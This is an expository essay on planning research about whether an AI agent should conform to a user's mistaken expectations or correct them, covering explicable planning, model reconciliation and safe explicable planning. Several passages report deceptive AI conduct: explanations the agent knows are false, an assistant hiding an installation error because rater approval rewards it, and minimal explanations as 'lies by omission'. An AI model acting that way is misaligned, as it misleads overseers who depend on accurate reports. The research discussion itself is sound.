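# Should an Agent Conform to a User's Mistaken Expectations or Correct Them First?

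## The choice an agent faces when its user is wrong

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a rescue robot or a program that edits code at someone's request. Users sometimes hold false beliefs about the task. They may not know that a corridor has collapsed, or that the repair they asked for will leave the fault in place. An agent with better information then has to choose between conforming and correcting. To conform, it acts as the user expects and accepts the drawbacks. To correct, it first uses words or visible actions to make the user's beliefs more accurate, then acts on what it knows.

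Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions that reach a goal, began to formalize this choice in the mid-2010s, mostly with robots in mind. Language-model assistants now face it in ordinary office and programming work, where they often have access to files, error logs and settings that the user has not looked at.

### A robot, a commander and an old map

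*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (2017), by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, describes a robot that searches a building after a disaster while a human commander supervises from outside. The robot has to photograph a particular spot. On the commander's map, which was drawn before the disaster, one route is plainly the best, so the commander expects the robot to take it. But rubble now blocks a passage on that route, and collapsed walls elsewhere have opened passages that the map does not show.

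Two routes remain. One runs along a corridor where the robot must first clear rubble, which takes a lot of effort. The robot can justify this route to the commander with one message saying that the passage on the expected route has closed. The other route runs through the new openings and needs no clearing, so it is the best route for the robot. The old map shows walls where those openings are, so justifying this route takes three messages: two to report the opened passages and one to report the closed one.

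Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, see no need for the robot to report every change it finds, since the commander has a whole operation to run and too much detail would get in the way. The radio link out of a collapsed building may also carry little data. But the commander learns about the state of the building partly from what the robot does, and if the robot reports nothing, a move that makes no sense on the old map is hard to learn from.

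### The task and the two models of it

To say exactly where the robot and the commander differ, planning researchers write a task as M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩, in the notation of Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book-length treatment of the subject. The parts are these:

- F is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at p1" or "the passage from p1 to p8 is clear". A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment.
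- I is the starting state.
- G is the goal, the facts that must hold at the end. Other facts may turn out either way.
- A is the set of actions. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects: the facts add(*a*) that it makes true and the facts del(*a*) that it makes false.
- C gives each action a positive cost.

An agent can perform *a* in state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and doing so turns *s* into (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). For instance, the robot can move from p1 to p8 only if it is at p1 and the passage is clear. Afterwards it is at p8 and no longer at p1. Removing the rubble between p2 and p3 clears that passage, but this action has a high cost.

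A plan π = ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩ is a sequence of actions. It is valid if the agent can perform every action in order and the goal holds at the end. Its cost C(π, M) is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan fails in M. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost, written C\*(M).

The agent and the user each have their own version of M. The agent's model, Mᴬ, is what the agent believes about the task: the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. The user's model, Mᵁ, is what the user believes about the same task and about what the agent can and will do. The agent can't access Mᵁ directly, so it works with an estimate. A problem arises when a plan is optimal in the agent's model but not in the user's, that is, when C(π, Mᴬ) = C\*(Mᴬ) but C(π, Mᵁ) > C\*(Mᵁ).

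The three routes through the building differ in just this way:

| Route | In the agent's model | In the user's model | Corrections before it looks best to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected route | Impossible, rubble in the way | Optimal | None, but the robot cannot take it |
| The rubble corridor | Possible, with costly clearing | Possible, but a waste of effort | One |
| The new openings | Optimal | Impossible, walls in the way | Three |

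Telling the commander about the two openings shows that a seemingly impossible route is possible, while mentioning the blockage rules out a route that would otherwise still look better. For the rubble corridor, the commander needs to hear only about the blockage, because that route is already possible on the old map and just looks pointless.

A user with a perfect map can still fail to work out which route is best. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, distinguish this error from a difference between models, because such a user needs help with the reasoning and has no false belief to correct. Much of the formal work assumes that the user plans as well as the agent does. A busy commander may not, so corrections may be less effective than this work suggests.

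### Three kinds of mistake

The commander has the right goal and knows what the robot can do, but is mistaken about the world, and only because the starting state in Mᵁ is out of date.

A user can also be mistaken about the agent's abilities or intentions. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Asked to carry a block across a room, Fetch picks up the block, tucks, moves and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the balance problem expects the same plan without the tuck, which looks to them like wasted motion. A single correction, that Fetch must tuck its arm before moving, is enough to explain the plan. Users can overestimate or underestimate a robot's abilities. A commander may think the robot can still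 use its hands when it can't, or may not know about a software update that lets it do more than before. The user may also not know that the robot's goal has changed, or may be unsure which of several goals it is pursuing.

The remaining kind of mistake concerns what the instruction will achieve. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for assistants whose users have misread their own problem, gives an everyday software example. A programmer runs a Python program and gets an error because Python cannot find a package, an add-on library of code. The programmer concludes that the package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, a separate installation with its own packages. The assistant can reinstall the package as asked, but the error will come back.

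Such a request usually comes from a mistake about the world or the agent, in this case about which environment is active. Unlike in the robot example, the mistake is part of the instruction itself, so an assistant that conforms by reinstalling the package does extra work without solving the user's problem. The robot that conforms by clearing the rubble also does extra work, but it still gets its photograph.

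Ruan and colleagues had people with software expertise read 100 real conversations between users and coding agents, each more than eight turns long. In 47 of them, the user's instruction left out something necessary or contained something wrong, and following it to the letter would not have finished the job in any of the 47. That last result is nearly true by definition, because the annotators were looking for missing or mistaken requirements. Of the 47 instructions, 24 were only incomplete, so the user had asked for something wrong in 23 of the 100 conversations. That is a large share, though the sample is small and leaves out short conversations.

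*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) formalises this kind of mistake. The user instructs the agent through a reward function, a numerical score that the agent tries to maximise. The user picks a reward function that would, in Mᵁ, lead to the outcomes they want. It is misspecified if some behaviour that is optimal under it in Mᴬ fails to produce those outcomes. In the paper's smallest example, the agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The user wants the safe state but confuses the two switches, so they reward pressing the wrong one. An agent that maximises this reward ends up in the unsafe state.

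As long as the supervisor has to agree that the reward is correct, no other reward would help, because any reward the supervisor accepts makes the agent press the switch that the supervisor believes is safe. This holds only if the reward is for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state instead, the agent would reach it even if the supervisor had mixed up the switches. Mechergui and Sreedharan's proposed remedy also focuses on outcomes. The agent should infer from the reward which outcomes the user expected, since these carry over from the user's model to the agent's, and then either bring them about or recognise that it cannot.

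### What the agent can do

In the building, the robot conforms by heading for the corridor, clearing the rubble and sending the one message it cannot avoid. The commander sees a plan that makes sense on a nearly unchanged map, but still believes that two open passages are closed. An agent cannot always conform perfectly. Rubble blocks the expected route in the building, and a Fetch robot might fall over if it drove off with its arm out, as its user expects.

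If the robot corrects the user first, it sends three messages and then goes through the openings. In the Python case, the assistant tells the programmer that the package is present but the wrong environment is active, and then switches environments. The agent must also decide how much to correct. It can give the shortest set of corrections that makes its plan look right to the user, or explain every difference between the two models.

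Acting on its own model without saying so takes the agent the fewest steps and messages, but the commander sees a robot heading for a wall. Sreedharan and colleagues, discussing a variant of the same building, point out that a commander in this position may judge a valid plan to be poor or even unsafe. A commander who thinks a plan is unsafe has good reason to stop it. Where the user sees only the result, silence may cause no friction. For example, the assistant switches environments, the error disappears, and the programmer concludes that reinstalling works.

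Asking makes sense when the agent is unsure what the user knows or wants. The robot might ask whether the commander has heard that a passage collapsed. If the commander has, the robot may have nothing left to explain. Some questions are less useful, however. An assistant that asks which version of the package to reinstall learns nothing about the real fault. Ruan and colleagues have a separate label for this kind of clarification, which accepts the user's mistaken view of the problem.

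An agent can also combine these options, and there could be others. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues write in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that an agent must decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control. An agent that refuses or transfers control must still decide how much of its reasoning to explain to the user.

### Where the positions part

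In research on explicable planning, the agent conforms by choosing, from the plans it can carry out, one as close as possible to what the user expects. In research on model reconciliation, the agent corrects the user by keeping its own best plan and explaining which differences between their models make the plan look wrong. According to legibility research, the agent can also inform through the action itself, by behaving so that an observer quickly works out its goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found that such behaviour can conflict with what an observer would have predicted. Balanced planning chooses the plan and the explanation together to minimise the combined cost of acting and communicating. Work on decision-theoretic communication, which Mirsky and colleagues survey briefly, weighs the benefit of each exchange of information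 against its cost.

All of these need some estimate of what the user believes, but they differ in how much they assume. The original work on model reconciliation assumes that the agent has the user's full model, written in the same formal language as its own, though Chakraborti and colleagues admit that a real robot would have to learn it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects this assumption as unrealistic for robots that help people in daily life, because users will not write out everything they believe. It instead uses a language model to predict how the user's model differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's own records. If the estimate is wrong, the agent may conform to an expectation the user does not have or explain what the user already knows.

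The agent may also be the one who is mistaken, though the formal set-ups mostly treat Mᴬ as the standard and Mᵁ as the model to repair. Chakraborti and colleagues note in passing that the robot's model need not be true, and that the robot can explain only what it believes. If the robot's sensors have misread a dangerous gap as a clear passage, its three corrections leave the commander worse informed than the old map did, whereas a robot that conforms to the commander's expectations stays out of the gap.

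The positions also differ in how they count costs. The balanced planner in the building example adds the number of corrections to the plan's extra cost, both measured from the robot's side. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the commander's effort to understand the corrections. A sum for a single task also leaves out the value of a corrected map for later tasks. A commander who will send in three more robots that afternoon benefits much more from knowing about the two openings than one who is about to go home.

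The deepest disagreement is over whether the agent should aim for a plan that looks right to the user or for a user who can judge the plan correctly. An agent can make a plan look right by choosing an explicable one, by explaining it honestly, or by lying. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that if explanations no longer have to agree with the agent's own model, the same method will generate explanations that the agent knows to be false. The risk of deception grows when the user's approval also shapes the agent's training. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that tries to install software, fails, and hides the error message. A person who sees only the clean log, and reads it optimistically, rates this above an honest failure, so training on such ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors.

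## The case for acting as the user expects

People plan their actions around what they expect others to do. A driver who sees the next car holding its lane with no indicator on will pull forward, assuming it will stay there. If that car is autonomous and suddenly cuts across, it may cause a collision even if it measured the gap correctly, because the other driver has already started to move. Conforming makes the most sense in cases like this, where a surprise endangers people and the agent has no time to tell them what it will do.

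Unexpected behavior can also frighten passengers. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. These may be optimal for a machine with superior sensing and steering, but a passenger who judges them by human driving ability finds them reckless. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) imagines a robot that has to darken a room. It can lower the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking them may be easiest for a robot that has trouble moving around. Few people would accept that explanation, however accurate. They expect the robot to use the switch partly because they care about the bulbs, a concern missing from the robot's model. Conforming to users' expectations gives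 an agent some protection against such gaps in its model.

Explanations also take up attention. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that they add to a person's mental load, especially in a critical mission or when the agent has several things to correct, and that in some settings the agent cannot communicate at all. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover with limited bandwidth. A factory worker at the next bench may not care about the robot's reasons and just want to get on with their own job. Conforming can also be temporary. A robot that has just received new manoeuvres in a software update could keep mostly to its old ones and introduce the rest gradually, to avoid alarming its user. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, add that an agent that ignores its teammates' expectations may lose their trust and make the team perform worse.

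### What makes a plan explicable

Chakraborti and colleagues set two conditions for an explicable plan π. In the notation introduced earlier, they are:

1. C(π, Mᴬ) < ∞
2. C(π, Mᵁ) ≈ C\*(Mᵁ)

The agent must be able to carry out its plan and reach the goal, and the plan must look about as good to the user as the best plan they can think of. The agent's plan does not have to be optimal in the agent's model. In the collapsed building, the robot can take two routes. The rubble corridor is the more explicable one because the other route is impossible on the commander's old map.

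The sign ≈ leaves open how close is close enough. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a quantity to minimise:

C(π, Mᴬ) + α · dist(π, πᵁ)

Here πᵁ is the plan the user expects, dist measures how much the agent's plan differs from it, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to that difference. If α is zero, the agent ignores the user's expectations. If the user would be equally happy with several plans, the agent measures the distance to the nearest one.

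Sreedharan and colleagues use the user's model to guide the agent's planning, but check every step against the agent's own model. A plan based only on the user's model may be impossible to carry out or take far too many resources.

### Measuring the distance from what the user expects

Kulkarni and colleagues compute dist by combining three measures that planning researchers had developed for comparing plans. Each runs from 0 for a match to 1 for no overlap. Using the difference in cost between the two plans in the user's model instead would work only if the agent knew what costs the user had in mind and the user cared about nothing else.

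- *Action distance* compares the sets of actions in the two plans: 1 − |A(π) ∩ A(πᵁ)| / |A(π) ∪ A(πᵁ)|. The Fetch robot's plan has four actions and its user expects all of them except the arm tuck, so the distance is 0.25.
- *Causal link distance* applies the same formula to causal links. A link consists of an action, a fact that it makes true, and the next action, which needs that fact. Tucking the arm makes it possible for Fetch to move, and the user's plan contains no such link.
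- *State sequence distance* compares the states that the plans pass through, position by position. For plans of lengths n ≥ n′ it is (1/n)[Σ d(sₖ, sₖᵁ) + n − n′], where the sum runs over the first n′ positions and d is the share of facts on which two states differ, 1 − |s ∩ sᵁ| / |s ∪ sᵁ|. Every surplus state in the longer plan counts as a complete mismatch.

None of these distances is adequate alone. A car that signals and then moves left performs the same set of actions as one that moves left and then signals, so the action distance between them is zero, even though signaling after the move is too late to help anybody. State sequence distance captures this difference but exaggerates others. For example, Fetch's one extra tuck shifts every later state by one position.

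Kulkarni and colleagues therefore used people's judgements to decide how much each of the three distances should count. Twenty licensed drivers watched simulated drives and marked each action as explicable or not. Nearly all of them judged eight plans. A plan's score was the fraction of its actions marked explicable. The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the score from the distances. It accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores for the car and 75 percent in a second domain with a delivery robot. Sreedharan and colleagues caution that nobody knows which plan a person had in mind when scoring, so the nearest expected plan is only a stand-in for it.

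The drivers' answers to a questionnaire also supplied the user's model. All 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes, so the model included that expectation. It left out two questions on which the drivers disagreed. The resulting model describes a typical driver, and a particular passenger may expect something else.

Expectations can also change while the agent is acting. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) assumes that the user forms a new expectation from the current state after seeing some of the robot's actions. It scores a plan by how likely the user's model is to generate it, rather than by plan distance. This score does not work if the robot's model and the user's model describe the task in different terms.

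### Searching for the plan

When the agent has the user's model, it can use an algorithm called reconciliation search, which involves no explaining despite its name. The inputs are the two models, a distance function and a maximum cost. The search goes as follows:

1. Start from the initial state with an empty plan.
2. From the states reached so far, pick the one whose partial plan looks most explicable. To judge this, compare the partial plan with one that leads to the same state in the user's model.
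3. If the state meets the goal, save the plan that led there.
4. Extend the partial plan with each action that the agent's model allows, and discard any extension that exceeds the maximum cost.
5. If an extension reaches an old state by a more explicable path, reopen that state.
6. Repeat until no states remain, and return the saved plans.

A search for the plan closest to what people expect can't stop at the first good plan, as most searches could, because each new action can raise or lower a plan's score. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. That plan looks fine until the last step. Another plan may start oddly but end up closer to what people expect.

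The researchers tested the method on 13 new driving problems, with ten people as judges. The explicable plans scored higher than the most efficient plans on all 13. On six problems they were just as efficient, so the agent could conform without losing efficiency, provided it knew which of the equally efficient plans to choose. On the other seven, the explicable plans were less efficient.

Whenever the delivery robot had a drink to carry, acting as the user expected made its plan less efficient. Its most efficient plan put the cup on the same tray as an electronic device, while the explicable plan, which matched the user's expectations, took them on separate trips. Nine judges preferred the explicable plans and gave some of the lowest scores to plans that stacked cups on top of devices. Their preference was reasonable because a cup can tip over, and a domain expert had written that risk into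 the user's model as a penalty. Conforming worked better in this case because the user's model was more careful than the robot's, so it is a stretch to call the user mistaken.

### Learning expectations from people's labels

Often the agent has no model of the user to search with. Zhang and colleagues get around this by asking people what each action seems to be for. In their example, a rover has to put a resource in a storage area and observe two locations. An observer watches one action at a time and labels it "collect", "store" or "observe", or leaves it blank if it seems to serve no purpose. A plan's explicability is the fraction of its actions that receive a label:

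θ(π) = (number of actions with a label) / (number of actions)

The rover first drives to a resource and loads it, which the observer labels "collect". The observer expects it to head for storage next. Instead, it drives toward something it could observe, so the observer labels the move "observe". Then it drives straight back, and the observer leaves that move unlabeled.

The detour gets the highest score even though the observer did not expect it. These labels record whether a person can make sense of an action, which is a weaker test than whether they would have predicted it. A plan can therefore score well without closely matching the observer's expectations.

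Zhang and colleagues train a conditional random field on labelled examples. This is a statistical model that labels the items in a sequence while taking neighbouring labels into account. The agent can generate a batch of plans within a cost limit, predict labels for each and pick the plan with the best score. Alternatively, it can use the predictions while planning. For each possible next state, the planner sketches a rough completion of the plan, predicts labels for the whole sequence, and combines the score with an estimate of the remaining cost. It then moves to the state with the best combined value.

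To test this with people, the researchers had a robot build towers from blocks that looked identical but were either light or heavy. The robot could tell them apart by markers, and heavy blocks took it more effort to lift. It therefore sometimes made several moves with light blocks to avoid one move with a heavy block, which seemed roundabout to an onlooker. The training set came from 23 problems with towers three blocks high, which the researchers expanded to about 15,000 examples by swapping the names of the blocks. They then recruited 13 people on campus to watch videos of the robot solving eight new problems with towers three to five blocks high, once with the plan that took the least effort and once with the explicable planner.

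| | Cheapest plan | Explicable planner |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that people could label | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average rating for comprehensibility, out of 10 | 6.92 | 9.65 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the researchers chose test problems where the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the differences would probably be smaller on ordinary problems. The participants also had nothing to do except watch and label. The study is good evidence that the planner finds plans people can follow. But the argument for conforming depends on whether a worker beside the robot would be safer or less distracted, which the study did not measure.

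Conforming lengthened plans only modestly in a simulation with the rover. Zhang and colleagues had the planner favour plans in which an observer could guess the next task, which also made the plans more explicable. Across six trials, average plan length grew by between almost nothing and 12 percent.

### How much the agent gives up

Even when the average cost is small, the cost of a single plan can be disastrous. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023) object in *Safe Explicable Planning* that the weighted sum does not limit the cost an agent will accept. With α at 10, a plan that is half a unit closer to the user's expectation can justify five extra units of cost, whether those units represent seconds or water on a live socket. Reconciliation search does take a maximum cost, but Kulkarni and colleagues deliberately set it high to avoid missing the most explicable plans.

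In Hanni and colleagues' example, a robot has to hand someone a box, and the person expects it at a nearby spot, next to a cup. The robot should put the box there if the cup is empty, but further away if the cup is full, because a spill could cause an electric shock. The person may not be able to see whether the cup is full, so they expect the box at the nearby spot in both cases. A robot that gives too much weight to their expectations will put it there even when the cup is full.

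Their remedy is to limit the loss first and conform as far as the limit allows. Actions can now have uncertain results, so the agent needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Write Vᴬ(π, s) for the total reward that policy π can expect from state s in the agent's model, with later rewards counting for less, and Vᵁ(π, s) for the same quantity in the user's model. The agent then has to

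maximise Vᵁ(π, s) subject to Vᴬ(π, s) ≥ δ · Vᴬ\*(s) in every state s,

where Vᴬ\*(s) is the best the agent could do and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With δ = 0.95, the agent may give up at most 5 percent of its achievable reward to look right to the user.

The designer can sometimes work out a sensible δ from the task. In one test, an agent walks along a cliff to a goal. It knows the edge is firm, but the user thinks it might slip. The direct route along the edge earns 94 points and the longest detour earns 90, so setting δ to 90/94, about 0.957, allows the detour. On a longer version of the cliff with δ = 0.95, the agent moved away from the edge, though not as far as the user wanted.

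Finding such a policy can take a lot of computing, since even a 4-by-5 cliff world has over four billion policies. Hanni and colleagues first rule out actions bound to break the limit. Their exact method then starts from the agent's best policy and makes it worse one action at a time. It drops a line of search once any state falls below the limit, and keeps the policies that look best to the user. At δ = 0.90, it examined about 149,000 policies in 90 minutes on a laptop and found three that were equally defensible. A greedy method, which makes only changes the user would welcome and stops when none are left, found one of the three in under a second.

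They also tried the greedy method on a real robot that had to bring a napkin to a dining table. The user expected it to reach over and put the napkin by her plate, not realising that a vase of water restricted its arm. The robot's best plan was to leave the napkin beside the vase, far from her. At δ = 0.85 it instead drove its base round to her side and put the napkin by the plate. At δ = 0.80 it moved the vase out of the way first. Both times the napkin ended up where she expected, though she had not expected the robot to drive round the table or move the vase.

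The limit gives less protection than the word "safe" suggests. Hanni and colleagues assume that dangerous behaviour earns low reward, but a rare disaster can have little effect on the average. In the cliff world, a fall loses 100 points. If the edge were slippery, a route with a 2 percent chance of falling would lose about four points on average. The harmless detour loses as much, so a limit that allows the detour would also allow the risky route.

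*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) deals with this by setting separate limits on lost task performance and on safety cost. The agent learns by trial and error, and the method is meant to limit risk both during and after learning. It builds on work by Gong and Zhang, who brought explicability into reinforcement learning by comparing the behaviour a policy is likely to produce with the behaviour the user expects, but traded this off against reward in a weighted sum. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang tested their method in simulation and on a physical robot. Separate limits seem clearly better to me than a single one, but someone still has to define what counts as a safety cost, and the limit won't cover hazards left out of that definition.

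### Changing the surroundings

Sometimes no plan the agent can carry out comes close to what people expect. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot waiter that serves two booths. Customers expect it to go between two tables, but it cannot fit through and has to go around. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest changing the restaurant by adding two barriers, so that customers can see the gap is closed and expect the robot to go around.

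The barriers change what the customers believe but leave the robot's path the same, so by the definitions used here they correct the customers more than they help the robot conform. In other cases, a designer could clear an obstacle to make the expected route possible or easy. A redesign can also prevent surprises by stopping the robot from doing its job, as locking it in a cage would stop it from serving food.

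Whether a change is worth making depends on how often the task is repeated. Sreedharan and colleagues add the cost of the barriers, the cost of the robot's plans and the inexplicability of its behaviour. They assume that surprise wears off, so each visit counts for a fraction γ of the previous one, and T visits count as (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) first-time surprises. With γ = 0.9, ten visits count as about 6.5. In their demonstration, the barriers were worth building for ten visits but not for one.

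The case for conforming also weakens over a long working relationship, because unexpected behavior surprises users less each time they see it, while an explicable plan takes the same extra work every time. A delivery robot that carries drinks and devices separately to suit its users still makes the second trip on its hundredth delivery, even if everyone in the office stopped caring months ago.

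## The case for correcting the user first

A user who remembers a correction needs to hear it only once, so correcting can spare the agent from repeatedly choosing worse plans to match the user's expectations. Those plans can be much worse. In a 2018 study by Chakraborti and colleagues, a simulated rescue robot worked with a commander whose map was outdated. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 units and took an average of 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that already looked best on the old map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16 units. The two cost averages come from different sets of trials, so they are only roughly comparable. An agent can also correct the user when it cannot conform. For example, if rubble blocks every route the commander would expect, the robot can still explain the route it takes.

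An explanation also lets the user object to the agent's reasoning. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a planning assistant for emergency commanders, proposing a firefighting plan that alerts the fire chief before large engines go out and again before rescuers do. The commander sees no need for the alerts and asks for an explanation, so RADAR lists the two rules in its model that require them. The commander accepts the rule about rescuers, rejects the one about engines, and gets a new plan based on the amended model. If RADAR had dropped both alerts to match the commander's expectations, the plan would have lacked a necessary alert, and nobody would have found the error about the engines if it had kept both without comment.

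*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* also lets users reply to the robot's explanations. The robot, a wheelchair-mounted arm, may fail to open a drawer because its model lists the drawer as already open. After the robot explains this, the user can say that the drawer is closed, and the robot updates its model. Users can't fix every problem this way, because teaching the robot a new object or skill often takes an expert.

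A user's approval also means more when they know the facts. In the collapsed building, a commander with the old map will accept the harder rubble corridor only because they think walls block the other route, so they have not compared the two. They might know that the newly opened rooms sit above a gas main, but they have no reason to mention it until the robot tells them about the openings.

### What counts as an explanation

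Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) define a model reconciliation problem as ⟨π\*, ⟨Mᴬ, Mᵁ⟩⟩, where π\* is an optimal plan in the agent's model.

To compare the two models, the method breaks each one into a set of short statements, written Γ(M). Examples are "the passage from p1 to p8 is clear at the start" and "moving requires a tucked arm". Each correction either adds to the user's model one statement that belongs to Γ(Mᴬ) or removes one that does not, so the agent can tell the user only what it believes itself.

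An explanation is a set of corrections that turns Mᵁ into a new model M′ in which the plan looks less wasteful:

C(π\*, M′) − C\*(M′) < C(π\*, Mᵁ) − C\*(Mᵁ)

Each side is the gap between the cost of the agent's plan and the cost of the best plan the user can think of. An explanation is complete if it closes the gap, so that C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′). In a later book, Sreedharan and colleagues count only complete explanations as solutions.

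### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues want explanations to be complete, short, easy to compute and safe from being overturned by later facts. These aims conflict, and each of their four kinds of explanation gives up something:

- A *plan patch explanation* lists every difference that concerns an action in the plan. It is easy to compute but may be incomplete. For the route through the new openings, it would report both openings but not the blocked passage, because the robot never goes there. The commander would still prefer the old route.
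- A *model patch explanation* lists every difference between the two models. It is complete and easy to compute, but can be very long.
- A *minimally complete explanation* is the shortest complete one.
- A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest one that stays complete whatever else the user later learns from the agent's model.

The Fetch robot shows how they differ. The user knows that Fetch can tuck its arm, and that it can lower its torso with a separate crouch action, but does not know three facts:

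- *Arm rule:* moving requires a tucked arm.
- *Torso rule:* moving requires a lowered torso.
- *Tuck effect:* tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

All three facts concern actions in Fetch's plan (pick up, tuck, move, put down), so the plan patch and the model patch both list all three. The table shows what happens if the user learns only some of them, assuming every action costs the same.

| What the user learns | Best plan in the user's model | Does Fetch's plan look optimal? |
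|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | No, the tuck looks wasted |
| Arm rule | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| Torso rule | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | No, it looks impossible |
| Tuck effect | Pick up, move, put down | No, the tuck looks wasted |
| Arm rule and torso rule | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | No, it looks impossible |
| Arm rule and tuck effect | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
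| Torso rule and tuck effect | Fetch's plan, or the same plan with a crouch instead of the tuck | Yes, tied for best |
| All three | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |

The arm rule alone is the minimally complete explanation, but a later fact can overturn it. If the user later learns the torso rule too, they will think Fetch has to tuck and crouch separately, and a plan that made sense before will look impossible.

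An explanation that combines the tuck effect with either rule is monotonic, because Fetch's plan stays optimal when the user learns the remaining fact. Chakraborti and colleagues use the version with the torso rule, which leaves out the arm rule, so a minimally monotonic explanation need not include the minimally complete one.

### Searching for the shortest explanation

Ordinary planning searches through states of the world. To find a minimally complete explanation, the agent searches through models instead:

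1. Start with the user's model and no corrections.
2. Among the models not yet checked, take one that needs the fewest corrections.
3. Find the best plan in that model. If the agent's plan costs the same, return the corrections and stop.
4. Otherwise, apply each remaining correction separately and add the resulting models to the list, leaving out any already checked.
5. Go back to step 2.

For Fetch, the search begins with the user's model, in which the robot's plan has four actions and the best plan has three. The search then creates three new models, each with one correction. In the model with the arm rule, the best plan has four actions, as many as the robot's plan, so the search stops. The search tries each correction alone before trying any pair, so it cannot miss a shorter explanation.

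The search can save time by first trying corrections to actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the user would currently expect, because other corrections cannot change how those two plans compare.

To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the agent starts from its own model and looks for the largest set of facts it can safely withhold. Fetch can withhold the arm rule or the torso rule, but not both. It can't withhold the tuck effect, because a user who knew only the two rules would think the plan impossible. If withholding a set of facts makes the plan look wrong, the search can skip every larger set that contains it.

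Both searches can be slow. Ten differences give 1,024 possible models, and each check requires solving a planning problem. On one block-stacking problem, Chakraborti and colleagues' search for the shortest complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* shows that deciding whether a short enough explanation exists is Σᵖ₂-complete. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. Here the choice is a set of corrections and the replies are alternative plans. Computer scientists generally believe these problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

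A faster version skips the search for the best plan in each model. It checks only that the agent's plan works, that it looks better than before or the user's expected plan now fails, and that every action in it contributes something that a later step or the goal needs. On two delivery problems, this version returned three corrections while the shortest complete explanation had five, so those users would still have seen a better plan than the agent's.

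Even an exact search can find several explanations with the same number of corrections. The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues reports that users may value these explanations differently, so an agent can't choose among them just by counting corrections.

### What people explain and what they understand

The 2018 study tested whether people explain plans this way and whether they understand such explanations. In its first part, 22 students took the robot's role. Each saw an accurate map with a route on it and a teammate's outdated map. They had to mark corrections on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the route would work and that no better one existed. Each student explained 12 routes.

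Twelve of the students had no further instructions, and they mostly reported every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people can give short explanations when asked, but these students mostly did not do so unprompted. The maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit, so a full report took little effort. Students were also more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added notes comparing the route with particular alternatives.

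In the second part, 27 people played the commander. They saw the robot's route on an outdated map and had to judge whether it was the best route or just a workable one. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 if they asked for an explanation. They could also pass. When the robot was following its own best plan, those who asked received a plan patch, a model patch or a minimally complete explanation.

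After asking for an explanation, participants chose the right answer in a large majority of cases. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

These results are encouraging, but someone who just trusted the robot would also have done well with the complete explanations, because the routes were the best available. The plan patches are a better test because, on several maps, they did not rule out a route that looked better than the robot's, and participants usually noticed. On those maps, the study counted "merely workable" as the correct answer, even though the robot's route was in fact the best. It therefore measured whether people draw the right conclusion from what the robot tells them, which they can do while still holding false beliefs about the building.

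### What a short explanation leaves out

Fetch's shortest explanation works only while the user does not know the torso rule, so the user's approval depends partly on a mistake that the agent could have corrected. That is awkward for a position meant to secure informed approval. Sreedharan and colleagues admit in their book that one could call minimal explanations "lies by omission", since they may rely on the user's false beliefs to stay short.

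Omission also makes it harder for the user to object. The commander could catch and reject RADAR's mistaken rule about fire engines only because the explanation listed it, which a shorter explanation might not have done.

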